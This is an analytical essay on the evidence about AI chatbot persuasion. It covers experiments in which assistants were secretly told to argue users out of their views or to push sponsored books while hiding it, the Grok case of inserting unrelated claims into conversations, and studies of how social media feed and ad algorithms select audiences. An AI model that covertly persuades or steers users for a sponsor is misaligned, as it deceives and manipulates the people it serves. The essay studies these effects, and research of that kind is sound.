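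This example assumes that people who seek out political conversations are harder to persuade. Velez and colleagues think this is likely, because such people tend to be the most politically engaged. But they could be easier to persuade. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* estimates that 15% of voters will seek election information from chatbots, and describes them as disproportionately young and Black, Hispanic or Asian, groups that include some of the most persuadable voters in recent elections. If the seekers would move 10 points and everyone else 2, the experiment would find an average effect of 3.6 points and ordinary use would produce 2.0, so the experiment would overstate the effect by less than a factor of two. To find out which case is closer to the truth, researchers have to ask people what they would choose before assigning them to a condition.

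Studying only ordinary use can lead to the opposite error. Suppose the conversations have no effect, but 65% of the people who seek them out already support a policy, compared with 45% of everyone else. A survey comparing users with non-users would show a 20-point gap, which could be mistaken for a powerful effect of chatbots. If users had started out less supportive than non-users, the same comparison could hide a real effect.

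### Users shape the answers they get

Hovland wrote about messages that were the same for everyone who received them. With a chatbot, users also influence the content, because its answers depend partly on what they write about themselves. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson of West Virginia, who spent hours going over a midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), a voter in Atlanta asked ChatGPT which candidate for governor was the most libertarian. It suggested Brad Raffensperger after the voter told it to go by the candidates' voting history.

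David Rand, who co-wrote several of the persuasion studies described earlier, told the newspaper that AI tends to mirror users' biases and to present candidates from the voter's own perspective. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select information that pushes people further in the direction they already lean, leaving them more confident but not necessarily better informed.

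A match between what a chatbot recommended and how someone voted is therefore very weak evidence of influence. For example, 100 voters might each tell a chatbot which party they prefer, be told to vote for that party's candidate, and do so. The advice would match all 100 votes even if every voter had already planned to vote that way.

Real effects can also cancel out in an average. If a chatbot moves 50 liberals 5 points to the left and 50 conservatives 5 points to the right, average opinion doesn't change, although the two groups end up 10 points further apart. To detect this, a researcher would have to record each person's starting position and measure movement relative to it.

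It isn't yet clear how much chatbots' political answers vary in practice. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that a team including the political scientist Adam Berinsky is studying this, but considers it too early for definitive conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

Velez and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of persuasion in conversations that users choose. They built an AI assistant with many of the features of a commercial product, such as web search and voice, and emailed invitations to almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People who signed up used the assistant for four weeks, so that it was familiar to them before the experiment began. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of these users into three groups for the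 next eight weeks, from early August to late September 2026:

- *Covert persuasion* (1,422 people). The assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's earlier position on a universal basic income. It was to do this briefly, and only when a conversation offered a natural opening.
- *Control* (1,106 people). The assistant had no such instruction.
- *One open conversation* (632 people). These people used the same assistant as the control group. In the final survey, they had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

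Participants chose their own topics and received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. Velez and colleagues had the assistant argue about basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it fits into conversations about jobs, money and automation. The assistant always argued against the user's earlier view, so the researchers could count movement towards the assistant's side as persuasion, whether that was for or against basic income.

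The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and some suggested economic topics to the assistant for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had had at least one conversation in which basic income came up. The assistant raised it in about 3.4% of the group's 92,308 conversations.

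Chances for persuasion would have been even rarer on most political subjects. Immigration came up in about 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%. People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each during the study, so at that rate they would have had one conversation about abortion for every 40 or so people.

At the end, 2,566 people (81% of each group) answered three questions about basic income. Covert persuasion had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the assistant argued for, with an interval from just below 0 to 0.069. This effect is narrowly significant on the one-sided test the researchers had registered in advance. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In seven weekly surveys during the experiment, covert persuasion had no detectable effect, and there was no sign of one building up over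 time.

In the open conversation, people who had supported basic income, and whose chatbots therefore argued against it, moved by 0.42 standard deviations, while opponents moved by 0.22. With covert persuasion the order was reversed, at 0.022 for supporters and 0.057 for opponents. It was harder for the assistant to work in arguments against basic income than arguments for it, so it reached supporters less, even though they had moved more in the survey experiment. The two covert estimates are small and imprecise, so the difference between them may be due to chance, but it is the kind of mismatch that Hovland described.

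### Why the gap is tenfold

Velez and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing between receiving a message and accepting it. Most participants received the argument rarely or never, and it did little to persuade those who did receive it. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. However, how rarely participants received the argument is only one of at least four differences between the two treatments.

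**Rarity.** Dividing the assignment effect of 0.034 by the 51-point difference in exposure, as in the first section, raises it only to about 0.07 standard deviations, with an interval from 0 to 0.136. (The difference is 51 points rather than 60 partly because the assistant sometimes mentioned basic income without arguing its assigned side.) Limited exposure therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and something else must explain the remaining factor of five.

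In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who heard the assistant argue its side heard it do so fewer than three times, on average, in eight weeks. Most of them therefore encountered less argument over the whole period than people in the open conversation did in one sitting, and it came up in passing, in conversations about something else.

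**Delay.** People in the open conversation answered the questions again right after it ended, while someone in the covert group might have last heard about basic income weeks earlier. To see whether fading could explain the difference, Velez and colleagues looked at the 24% of respondents whose messages gave the assistant an opening in the 24 hours before they completed the survey. Among them, the assignment effect was 0.099 standard deviations, or 0.14 after adjusting for exposure. Among people with an opening in the previous seven days, the figures were 0.059 and 0.087.

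Fading would produce this pattern, and even 0.14 is only about two-fifths of 0.36. But the analysis is a weak test of fading. People were not randomly assigned to write about the economy the day before the survey, and Velez and colleagues warn against treating these estimates as causal. The assistant also mentioned basic income in only about 11% of the conversations that contained an opening. Many people in the 24-hour group had probably heard nothing about it that day, so a fresh argument might have had a larger effect than 0.14.

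The researchers did not measure how much of the open conversation's effect lasted. They had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. In the tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot's effect on an index of three questions fell from 0.36 to 0.21 scale points in five weeks. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.2 standard deviations after five weeks. That would be three times the adjusted covert effect, down from five times.

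Some people in the open conversation may have guessed the study's purpose and changed their answers to please the researchers. People in the covert group had less reason to, since their ratings of whether the assistant was trying to persuade them were only 0.13 standard deviations higher than in the control group. If a third of the open conversation's effect came from wanting to please the researchers, 0.24 would remain. A third is roughly the share that fact-free arguments for Pierre Poilievre produced in Canada.

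Velez and colleagues also tested whether people exposed to more persuasion were persuaded more. They replayed four weeks of each person's conversations from before assignment to predict how often the covert assistant would find an opening to persuade them. The treatment could not have affected these predictions. The third of the covert group with the most predicted openings went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded. A one-standard-deviation increase in predicted exposure changed the effect by −0.003, with an interval from −0.045 to 0.038.

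The test was too imprecise to show that repetition has no effect. If every persuasive conversation had the same small effect, the 1.1 extra conversations in the top third would have added only about 0.03 standard deviations, and the interval easily includes a difference of that size between the two groups. People who talk a lot about the economy may also hold firmer opinions about it, which could offset the effect of hearing more arguments.

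The team's earlier test about social media is an intermediate case. The assistant argued covertly there too, but the researchers paid people to raise the subject and surveyed them soon afterwards, so rarity and delay had little effect on the result. Opinion moved by 0.17 standard deviations, about half as much as in the open conversation about basic income. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the subject was different and the comparison group heard both sides of the question. But the result suggests that a covert argument can change opinion reasonably well once the user is discussing the topic at some length. The effect had almost disappeared nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction.

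The experiment shows that an assistant like this one barely changed opinion in eight weeks, but not that rarity was the main reason. To test that, researchers would have to change one feature at a time, for example by surveying some people a month after an open conversation, or by limiting an openly persuasive chatbot to 54 words.

### Limits in both directions

The study's design probably made covert persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, and added features to the assistant to give it more opportunities to persuade. They expect an even smaller effect on opinions about abortion or a presidential race.

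Other features of the study may have made persuasion harder. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and a company could do more than add an instruction. It could train a model to be more persuasive or steer it towards slanted sources. People might also trust an assistant they had used for years more than one they had used for a month. Participants knew they were in a study, and the consent form had told them they might encounter persuasive information.

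The participants had selected themselves, too. The researchers randomised only about one person for every 1,600 they had invited. Of the people randomised, 83% had voted in 2024, compared with 72% of all registered voters in the three states, and 16% were registered Republicans, compared with 31%. Random assignment made the three groups comparable with each other, but not typical of voters. If politically engaged people are harder to influence, their overrepresentation would also have reduced the effect.

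Even the restrained version hurt the assistant's reputation. People in the covert group rated the assistant 0.12 standard deviations more biased than the control group did, and were 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. Velez and colleagues argue that this puts a commercial limit on covert persuasion, since a company that pushed harder would lose users.

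That may be right, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference of 0.11 standard deviations is about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale, and it is a difference in what people said they would do. The covert group's trust in the assistant did not measurably fall, and its members sent about as many messages as everyone else, though they were paid $4 a week to use it, so their behaviour is weak evidence too. Open persuasion seems to put people off much more. On a combined rating of the conversation, people who had argued about basic income scored the chatbot 0.45 standard deviations lower than people who had chatted about autumn.

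If users rarely raise a subject, a company could also have its chatbot bring it up unprompted. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball, and people noticed almost at once.

### Paying for conversations

A political campaign can't wait for voters to raise the right subject, so it has to pay for their attention. Chen and colleagues estimated what this would cost, which makes their study one of the few to put a price on receiving a message as well as accepting it. The calculation is

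$$\text{cost per persuaded voter} = \frac{\text{cost of exposing one person}}{\text{effect on that person}}$$

If a conversation costs $2.50 and raises support by 5 percentage points, 20 conversations produce one additional supporter, at a cost of $50. Chen and colleagues recruited people in three ways and compared the results with those of YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip.

| Method | Cost per person exposed | Assumed effect after a month (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
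|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, found through unpaid Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, found through Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, recruited on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

On these figures, chatbots look cheaper than conventional campaigning, but the ranking depends almost entirely on the third column. In the survey experiment, a video of a teacher and a conversation with the chatbot had the same effect, about 5 points after a month. Chen and colleagues then asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would survive if it ran as a YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, arguing that campaigns often have minimal effects and that experts tend to be overconfident, but they assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect.

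If the advertisement kept 14% of its survey effect, the experts' median answer, its effect would be 0.7 points and it would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The chatbot would cost about $340 to $530 per persuaded voter if it kept the same share. Whenever both methods lose the same proportion of their effect outside the survey, the chatbot costs 48 to 74 times as much as the advertisement. The chatbot is cheaper only if it keeps at least 48 times as large a share of its survey effect as the advertisement does.

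Some difference in that direction is plausible, because a person typing replies to a chatbot must be paying some attention, while a person waiting for a YouTube video to start may be looking at something else. But a factor of 48 is a lot to assume. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be overstating the chatbot's effect, because the transcripts suggested that people recruited on Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came from Meta. This is Hovland's problem again, since the 5 points come from people the researchers paid to take a survey, while the Meta advertisements attracted people who wanted to talk to a chatbot.

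Two other choices affect the result in opposite directions. The researchers priced the advertisement at $50 per thousand views, a figure practitioners had reported from the 2024 election. Google's figures were $2.70 to $8.10, which would lower the advertisement's cost to between about $5 and $16 per persuaded voter, even with the 1% assumption. The chatbots were models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models change opinions more, so conversations with them should cost less per persuaded voter. In every row of the table, a "persuaded voter" is someone who supports a policy, not someone who casts a different vote.

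The number of people willing to take part also limits what a campaign could do. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so persuading 5% of them would mean persuading 5,500 people. If a Meta advertisement reached 130 million American adults and they responded at the same rate as in the test, it would lead to about 1.1 million conversations, which would persuade about 57,000 people. Chen and colleagues suggest that this estimate could be an upper bound, because people may be more willing to respond to an advertisement from a university.

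### Voters who ask for advice

Campaigns would not have to pay for conversations that voters start on their own. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey, conducted just before the 2026 midterms, which found that 8% of American adults were using chatbots for information about the elections. That would be about 20 million people. *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다* (Lee, 2026) gives more detail from the same survey of 5,273 adults, conducted from 12 to 18 October. Of those who used chatbots this way, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked whether something they had heard elsewhere was accurate, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, asked for suggestions on how to decide their vote.

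Other polls give quite different impressions because they ask different questions. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 adults, 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so the share who do so at least occasionally could be much larger than 8%. But 63% were not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. All of these figures are self-reported and have the problems described earlier.

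Lee reports that in the Pew survey, 11% of adults under 50 sought election information from chatbots, compared with 4% of older adults, so roughly three-quarters of these users were under 50. If a pollster compared how they voted with how everyone else voted, any political difference between younger and older Americans would look like an effect of chatbots.

Interviews with voters suggest that many use chatbots to save time. Robert Siebelink, a Democrat in California, faced 61 candidates for governor and a list of less prominent contests. He uploaded the ballot to Claude, asked which candidates best matched his values, and finished in under half an hour, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Rikki Powers, a voter in Baltimore, spent about an hour on research with Claude's help, compared with around 20 hours for the previous election.

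Unlike in the eight-week experiment, the voter in these conversations raises the subject, wants an answer and intends to act on it within days or even minutes, so neither the rarity of the subject nor a delay before voting would weaken the effect much. In a contest for a school board or a judgeship, the voter may also have no opinion for the chatbot to overcome. Results for basic income from conversations about something else are weak evidence of how such voters would respond.

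The chatbot's influence in these cases is still hard to judge, because the voters would otherwise have used something else. Siebelink narrowed the race for governor to two Democrats, asked Claude how to vote strategically, and chose Xavier Becerra. A newspaper's voter guide might have led to the same choice, but we can't tell from an interview whether it would have. Velez told the newspaper that any judgement of these tools should consider the alternative, since few voters will spend hours researching their options at a county office.

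The number of people who have these conversations will probably grow. Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, report that 49% of American adults had used a chatbot by 2026, up from 33% in 2024. If more of them start asking about elections, the total effect could grow faster than the number of people asking, because the newcomers may be less set in their views. Suppose that the first 8% of adults to ask move by 2 points on average, which shifts opinion in the whole population by 0.16 points. If another 22% join them and move by 5 points, the total shift rises to 1.26 points. That is almost eight times the original shift, though fewer than four times as many people are asking. An estimate of the effect of ordinary use made in 2026 would then be far too low by the next presidential election, even if chatbots had become no more persuasive.

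## When ranking algorithms choose the audience

On social media, a ranking algorithm chooses much of what people see, whereas chatbot users decide what to ask. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) explains that platforms mostly recommend whatever their models predict will get views, clicks, watch time and other engagement. Who sees a message therefore depends on how the platform predicts each person will respond. This makes it hard to tell whether a message persuaded people or the platform showed it to people who already agreed.

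X ranks posts in its "For You" feed with a model based on Grok, its sister company's language model. The model predicts how likely a user is to respond to each post in various ways, and the feed ranks posts by a weighted sum of these probabilities. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists 15 kinds of response, from liking and replying to blocking the author, and notes that the predictions draw on what the user has engaged with before. In simplified form,

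$$\text{score} = w_{\text{like}}\,P(\text{like}) + w_{\text{reply}}\,P(\text{reply}) + \dots + w_{\text{block}}\,P(\text{block})$$

where each $P$ is a predicted probability for one user and one post, and each $w$ is a weight, negative for unwelcome responses such as blocking. This kind of ranking may be part of the reason why some posts from a single AI-written batch get tens of thousands of views and others almost none.

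Advertising works similarly, except that money also counts. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta holds an auction each time a user could see an advertisement. The winner depends on the advertiser's bid, the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, and the advertisement's estimated quality.

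### Two equally good appeals

Suppose a campaign has a language model write two appeals for a petition. They are equally effective. With either one, 30% of the cause's supporters sign and 5% of its opponents do. But appeal A happens to resemble posts that supporters have clicked on before, so the platform shows it to an audience that is 80% supporters. It shows appeal B to an even split. The signing rates are

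$$A: \; 0.8 \times 30\% + 0.2 \times 5\% = 25\%$$
$$B: \; 0.5 \times 30\% + 0.5 \times 5\% = 17.5\%$$

Appeal A seems to win easily, although the whole difference comes from the audiences.

The more persuasive appeal can even have the lower overall rate. If B persuaded 33% of supporters and 7% of opponents, it would beat A in both groups, but its overall rate would be 20%, 5 points below A's. Statisticians call this Simpson's reversal. Showing the appeals to more people would not fix the comparison, because the audiences would still differ.

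### Divergent delivery

Platforms offer advertisers A/B tests, which randomly divide users into those who may see advertisement A and those who may see B. Within each half, the usual auction still determines who actually sees the advertisement. The two advertisements therefore reach different mixes of people despite the random division, which Braun and Schwartz (2024) call *divergent delivery* in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*.

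Researchers helping the city of Detroit advertise jobs on Facebook and Instagram found that different advertisements reached different audiences. All 14 advertisements targeted the same group, adults under 41 living near the city, and together they reached 96,150 users. Women made up 52.2% of the audience for advertisements seeking a domestic violence officer, but 47.4% of the audience for those seeking a patrol officer. A 5-point gender gap would not distort most comparisons much. The bigger worry is that Meta's system also selects people by characteristics it does not report to advertisers, and the audiences may differ far more on those.

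Burtch and colleagues could check this because four of the five worked for Meta, one of them part-time. They compared audiences in 181,890 A/B tests on 86 characteristics, including the 72 numbers Meta's advertising system uses to summarise each user. In 22% of the comparisons, the two audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. Some of these differences arose because advertisers had chosen different audiences or budgets for the two versions. Among tests with matching settings, 14.4% of comparisons still exceeded the threshold when the advertiser had asked for purchases or similar actions, compared with 5.1% when the advertiser had asked only for awareness.

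The last two figures suggest that advertisers can reduce imbalance by asking Meta to reach as many people as possible, because predicted responses then have less influence on who sees each version. Burtch and colleagues also recommend giving each version the same budget, bid, schedule and placements, and showing each person the advertisement about once. Only three of the 181,890 tests met their strictest criteria. They found no evidence of imbalance in those three, or in 17 similar tests from the previous two years. This is encouraging, but 20 tests are not many, and they warn that no settings guarantee balance.

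They also argue that divergent delivery is not a fault. In the example above, a campaign that ran appeal A with the same settings would get more signatures per viewer, and that may be all it wants to know. But the test gives the wrong answer to a researcher asking which text is more persuasive. It also doesn't show how many of A's signers would have signed anyway. Meta can measure that with a separate test that withholds the advertisement from a random group, but Braun and Schwartz point out that this doesn't make two advertisements comparable, because each effect is still measured on a different audience.

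Dean Eckles and others objected that Facebook's delivery system could have distorted a field study of advertisements matched to people's psychological traits. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, the study's researchers agreed that such systems can threaten field studies in general, but argued that such distortion was highly unlikely to explain their results.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Another kind of experiment changes how posts are ranked without changing the posts themselves. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran one without X's cooperation, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers paid active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the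 final survey.

Before the study, about three-quarters of the participants used the algorithmic feed and the rest used the chronological one. The study therefore contains two experiments, one that switched the algorithm on for some people and one that switched it off for others.

Among the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction. It made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. It also made them 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all the policy and current-events questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21.

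Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. The estimated effect on the same index was 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction. The interval implied by the reported p-value runs from about −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a reversal of 0.12. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off detectably changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

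Part of the explanation seems to be that users kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for some participants. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while posts from news organisations made up 11.3% and 26.7%. People switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. People switched away from it did not detectably change whom they followed, so their chronological feeds still included accounts they had probably found through the algorithm.

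The researchers also estimated that if the newly switched users had gone back to the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher (interval 2.6 to 15.5) than for people who had never left it.

The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the change in opinions. Among people who had started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who weren't switched. In a group of 556, that gap is about ten people. Also, nobody in the study had the algorithm switched on and then off. The asymmetry comes from comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds before the study, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose the chronological feed may react differently for reasons the study didn't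 measure. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics made no difference.

The direction of the effect may also be specific to X in 2023. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the direction could be a by-product of ranking by engagement, which might favour other views on other platforms.

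Removing an exposure does not measure the effect of having introduced it, because beliefs can outlast the posts and people may follow the accounts the algorithm showed them. Suppose an algorithm raises the number of activists' posts in someone's feed from 10 a day to 20, and the person then follows accounts that supply 8 of the 10 extra posts. Switching the algorithm off would remove only 2 posts a day, so an experiment that did this would measure the effect of those 2 posts. A null result would be weak evidence about the effect of all 10 extra posts. An AI-run account that had gained followers through the algorithm would likewise keep much of its audience after the algorithm was switched off.

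### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known experiment on feed algorithms tested only the effect of switching them off. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), academics working with Meta replaced some users' algorithmic feed with a chronological one for three months around the 2020 American election. Princeton SPIA (2023) reports samples of about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

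The change led people to spend much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, it raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). But political polarisation, knowledge and other key attitudes did not measurably change.

This matches the null result from switching off X's algorithm, and may have the same cause, since the participants kept the friends, pages and groups they had collected under the algorithm. Iyer also notes that the participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, which influenced what those friends saw and passed on, so the experiment did not test Facebook without an algorithm.

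Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised a different objection in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, arguing that Meta's 63 emergency measures could account for a considerable part of the difference Guess and colleagues found between the two feeds. The algorithmic feed had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but the measures changed the algorithmic feed during the study. The 24% drop mentioned earlier comes from Bagchi and colleagues' separate Facebook data.

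For every 100 units of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained 59, a difference of 41%. Without a 24% cut, the algorithmic feed would have contained about 78 units (59 ÷ 0.76), and the difference would have been 22%. But the drop began on 3 November and the experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so the measures affected at most a little over half of the experiment. Allowing for that, the difference would have been about 32%. Both rough estimates assume that the measures caused the whole drop and did not affect the chronological feed. On either estimate, Facebook's algorithm still showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would have.

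Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different alternative to Facebook's usual ranking might have produced different results. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because Bagchi and colleagues were questioning the comparison feed, not the feed that replaced it. The experiment assigned participants at random and followed both groups over the same months, so it remains a fair comparison of a chronological feed with Facebook's feed as it was in late 2020. It is less certain that the result applies to other times. The chronological feed had more misinformation but less incivility, and if these had opposite effects on attitudes, they could have cancelled out. If Facebook had been using its ordinary ranking, the balance might have been different.

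Outsiders can't resolve this, because Meta has not published when most of the measures took effect or what each one did. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* treats the measures as part of a wider problem, in which academics rely on a platform's data and classifications, and nobody else can replicate their findings.

Two experiments since then have used browser extensions to rearrange people's feeds without relying on the platforms. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues changed how much partisan hostility 1,256 volunteers saw on X over ten days. Seeing more of it increased polarisation and seeing less reduced it, according to Science Media Centre Spain. Stray and colleagues report that the effect was about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale of warmth towards political parties. Removing posts can therefore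 affect polarisation, at least when they are the posts that matter.

Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. Together, the rankings reduced polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. Of the 17,095 people who installed the study's extension, the analysis included only the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and answered a survey. Such exclusions can bias a result, though the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the groups.

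### Weighting by the chance of being shown

When a platform has already shown a message to an unrepresentative audience, the main statistical correction is *inverse probability weighting*. Each person who saw the message counts for more if they had been unlikely to see it. If $p_i$ is the probability that person $i$ would be shown the message, and $y_i$ is 1 if they signed and 0 if they didn't, the estimated signing rate if all $N$ eligible people had seen it is

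$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \,\text{shown}} \frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

In the petition example, suppose 1,000 supporters and 1,000 opponents are eligible to see each appeal, and the platform shows each appeal to 1,000 people.

| Appeal and group | Chance of being shown | Shown | Signed | Signatures after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, supporters | 0.8 | 800 | 240 | 300 |
| A, opponents | 0.2 | 200 | 10 | 50 |
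| B, supporters | 0.5 | 500 | 150 | 300 |
| B, opponents | 0.5 | 500 | 25 | 50 |

Both appeals end up with 350 signatures from 2,000 eligible people, or 17.5%, and the false difference disappears. The researcher needs to know only each person's chance of being shown the appeal, not who was a supporter. This works only if, among people with the same recorded probability, chance determined who saw the message.

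**Unrecorded probabilities.** Outside researchers almost never know how likely each person was to be shown an appeal. Braun and Schwartz note that advertising platforms keep their selection criteria secret and may not even save them. A researcher who knew only that the platform had shown appeal A to half of the eligible people would give everyone the same weight and get 25% again. Weighting by age and gender would help only to the extent that they predict who saw the appeal. The ranking score can't replace the missing probabilities because it predicts how a person will respond to a post, not how likely they are to be shown it.

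**Probabilities of zero.** Many systems show only the highest-scoring items, so some people have no chance of seeing a given message. If the platform showed appeal A to every supporter and no opponents, the data would contain 300 signatures from supporters and nothing about how opponents would respond. The signing rate if all 2,000 people saw the appeal could be anywhere from 15% (if no opponents signed) to 65% (if all of them did). Weighting cannot make up for the missing data, so the researcher can only narrow the question to supporters.

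Very small probabilities are almost as bad. If each opponent had a 1% chance of seeing the appeal, about ten would see it, and each signature would count as 100. The true signing rate among opponents is 5%, but most of the time none of the ten would sign and the estimate would be 0%. A single signature would make it 10%.

### When clicks change the ranking

So far, the chance of seeing each appeal has stayed fixed. In practice, platforms update their predictions as people respond, so an early difference can grow. Suppose appeal A's first audience is 60% supporters, and 20% of that audience signs. Because supporters respond to A more often, the system then shows it to an audience that is 80% supporters, then 90%. The signing rate rises to 25% and then 27.5%, although the text hasn't changed.

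Luck alone can start this process. If the platform first shows two equally good appeals to 100 people each, and 17.5% sign on average, the signing rates will differ by 5 percentage points or more over a third of the time. A system that then favours the leader turns this chance difference into a lasting advantage. If the campaign has a language model write new appeals in the winner's style, the next round will also be based on that chance result.

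Braun and Schwartz describe another way an A/B test can mislead. Outside a test, a platform might soon stop showing a weak advertisement. During a test, it has to keep running the advertisement, so the system shows it to the people most likely to respond. If those people respond well to any advertisement, the weaker one may appear more effective.

Weighting can still work when the probabilities keep changing, but only if the platform records the probability each time it shows an item, before the person responds. An average calculated at the end would mix the early audience with the later one. Weighting also assumes that one person's response doesn't affect another's exposure. On social platforms it often does, because a like or reshare can bring a post to people who wouldn't otherwise have seen it.

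## When sponsors, platforms and campaigners have a stake

Platforms rank posts by predicted engagement largely because engagement earns them money. Money can also distort the evidence on AI persuasion. A company has a reason to change what its chatbot recommends if it earns money from the sale, and to publish the most flattering numbers if it benefits from a finding.

### Placement and persuasion

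Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well a chatbot can steer shoppers. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, with an average price of $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book. (The researchers later found that they couldn't deliver the books and paid out the retail price instead.)

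A fifth of the books on offer were randomly chosen to be secretly "sponsored". They were therefore no better or worse on average than the rest, and without any promotion people would have picked one about 20% of the time. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
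|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing search with a chatbot made little difference by itself, and the gap of 4.4 percentage points between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The second and third versions had the same interface and differed only in the instruction to persuade, so the 34-point gap between them measures the effect of what the model wrote, not where the books appeared.

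Models with this instruction wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an alternative, and attached caveats and warnings to the alternatives far more often. They rarely fabricated information. Shoppers were especially likely to choose a sponsored book when the model played down the alternatives, but the models chose their tactics in response to each shopper, so this doesn't show which tactics worked.

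The labels and warning reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The reported standard errors imply a 95% interval from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1, so the labels may have helped somewhat. Even a 12-point reduction would have left about half of the participants choosing a sponsored book. The comparison is slightly weakened because participants were not randomly assigned to see labels. The group without labels took part in January 2026, and the group with them took part in a second experiment in February.

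### What shoppers noticed

Salvi and colleagues measured detection by asking participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The score is the average share of the named books that were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias. With the openly persuasive chatbot, 22.3% of people noticed bias, and about 80% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives the score of 17.9%. The score was low mainly because most people noticed no bias, rather than because they named the wrong books.

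The score of 35.1% in the labelled version is harder to interpret, because someone who read a "Sponsored" label and still considered the chatbot's advice fair would score zero. The result therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of people overlooked the labels.

### A book or a dollar

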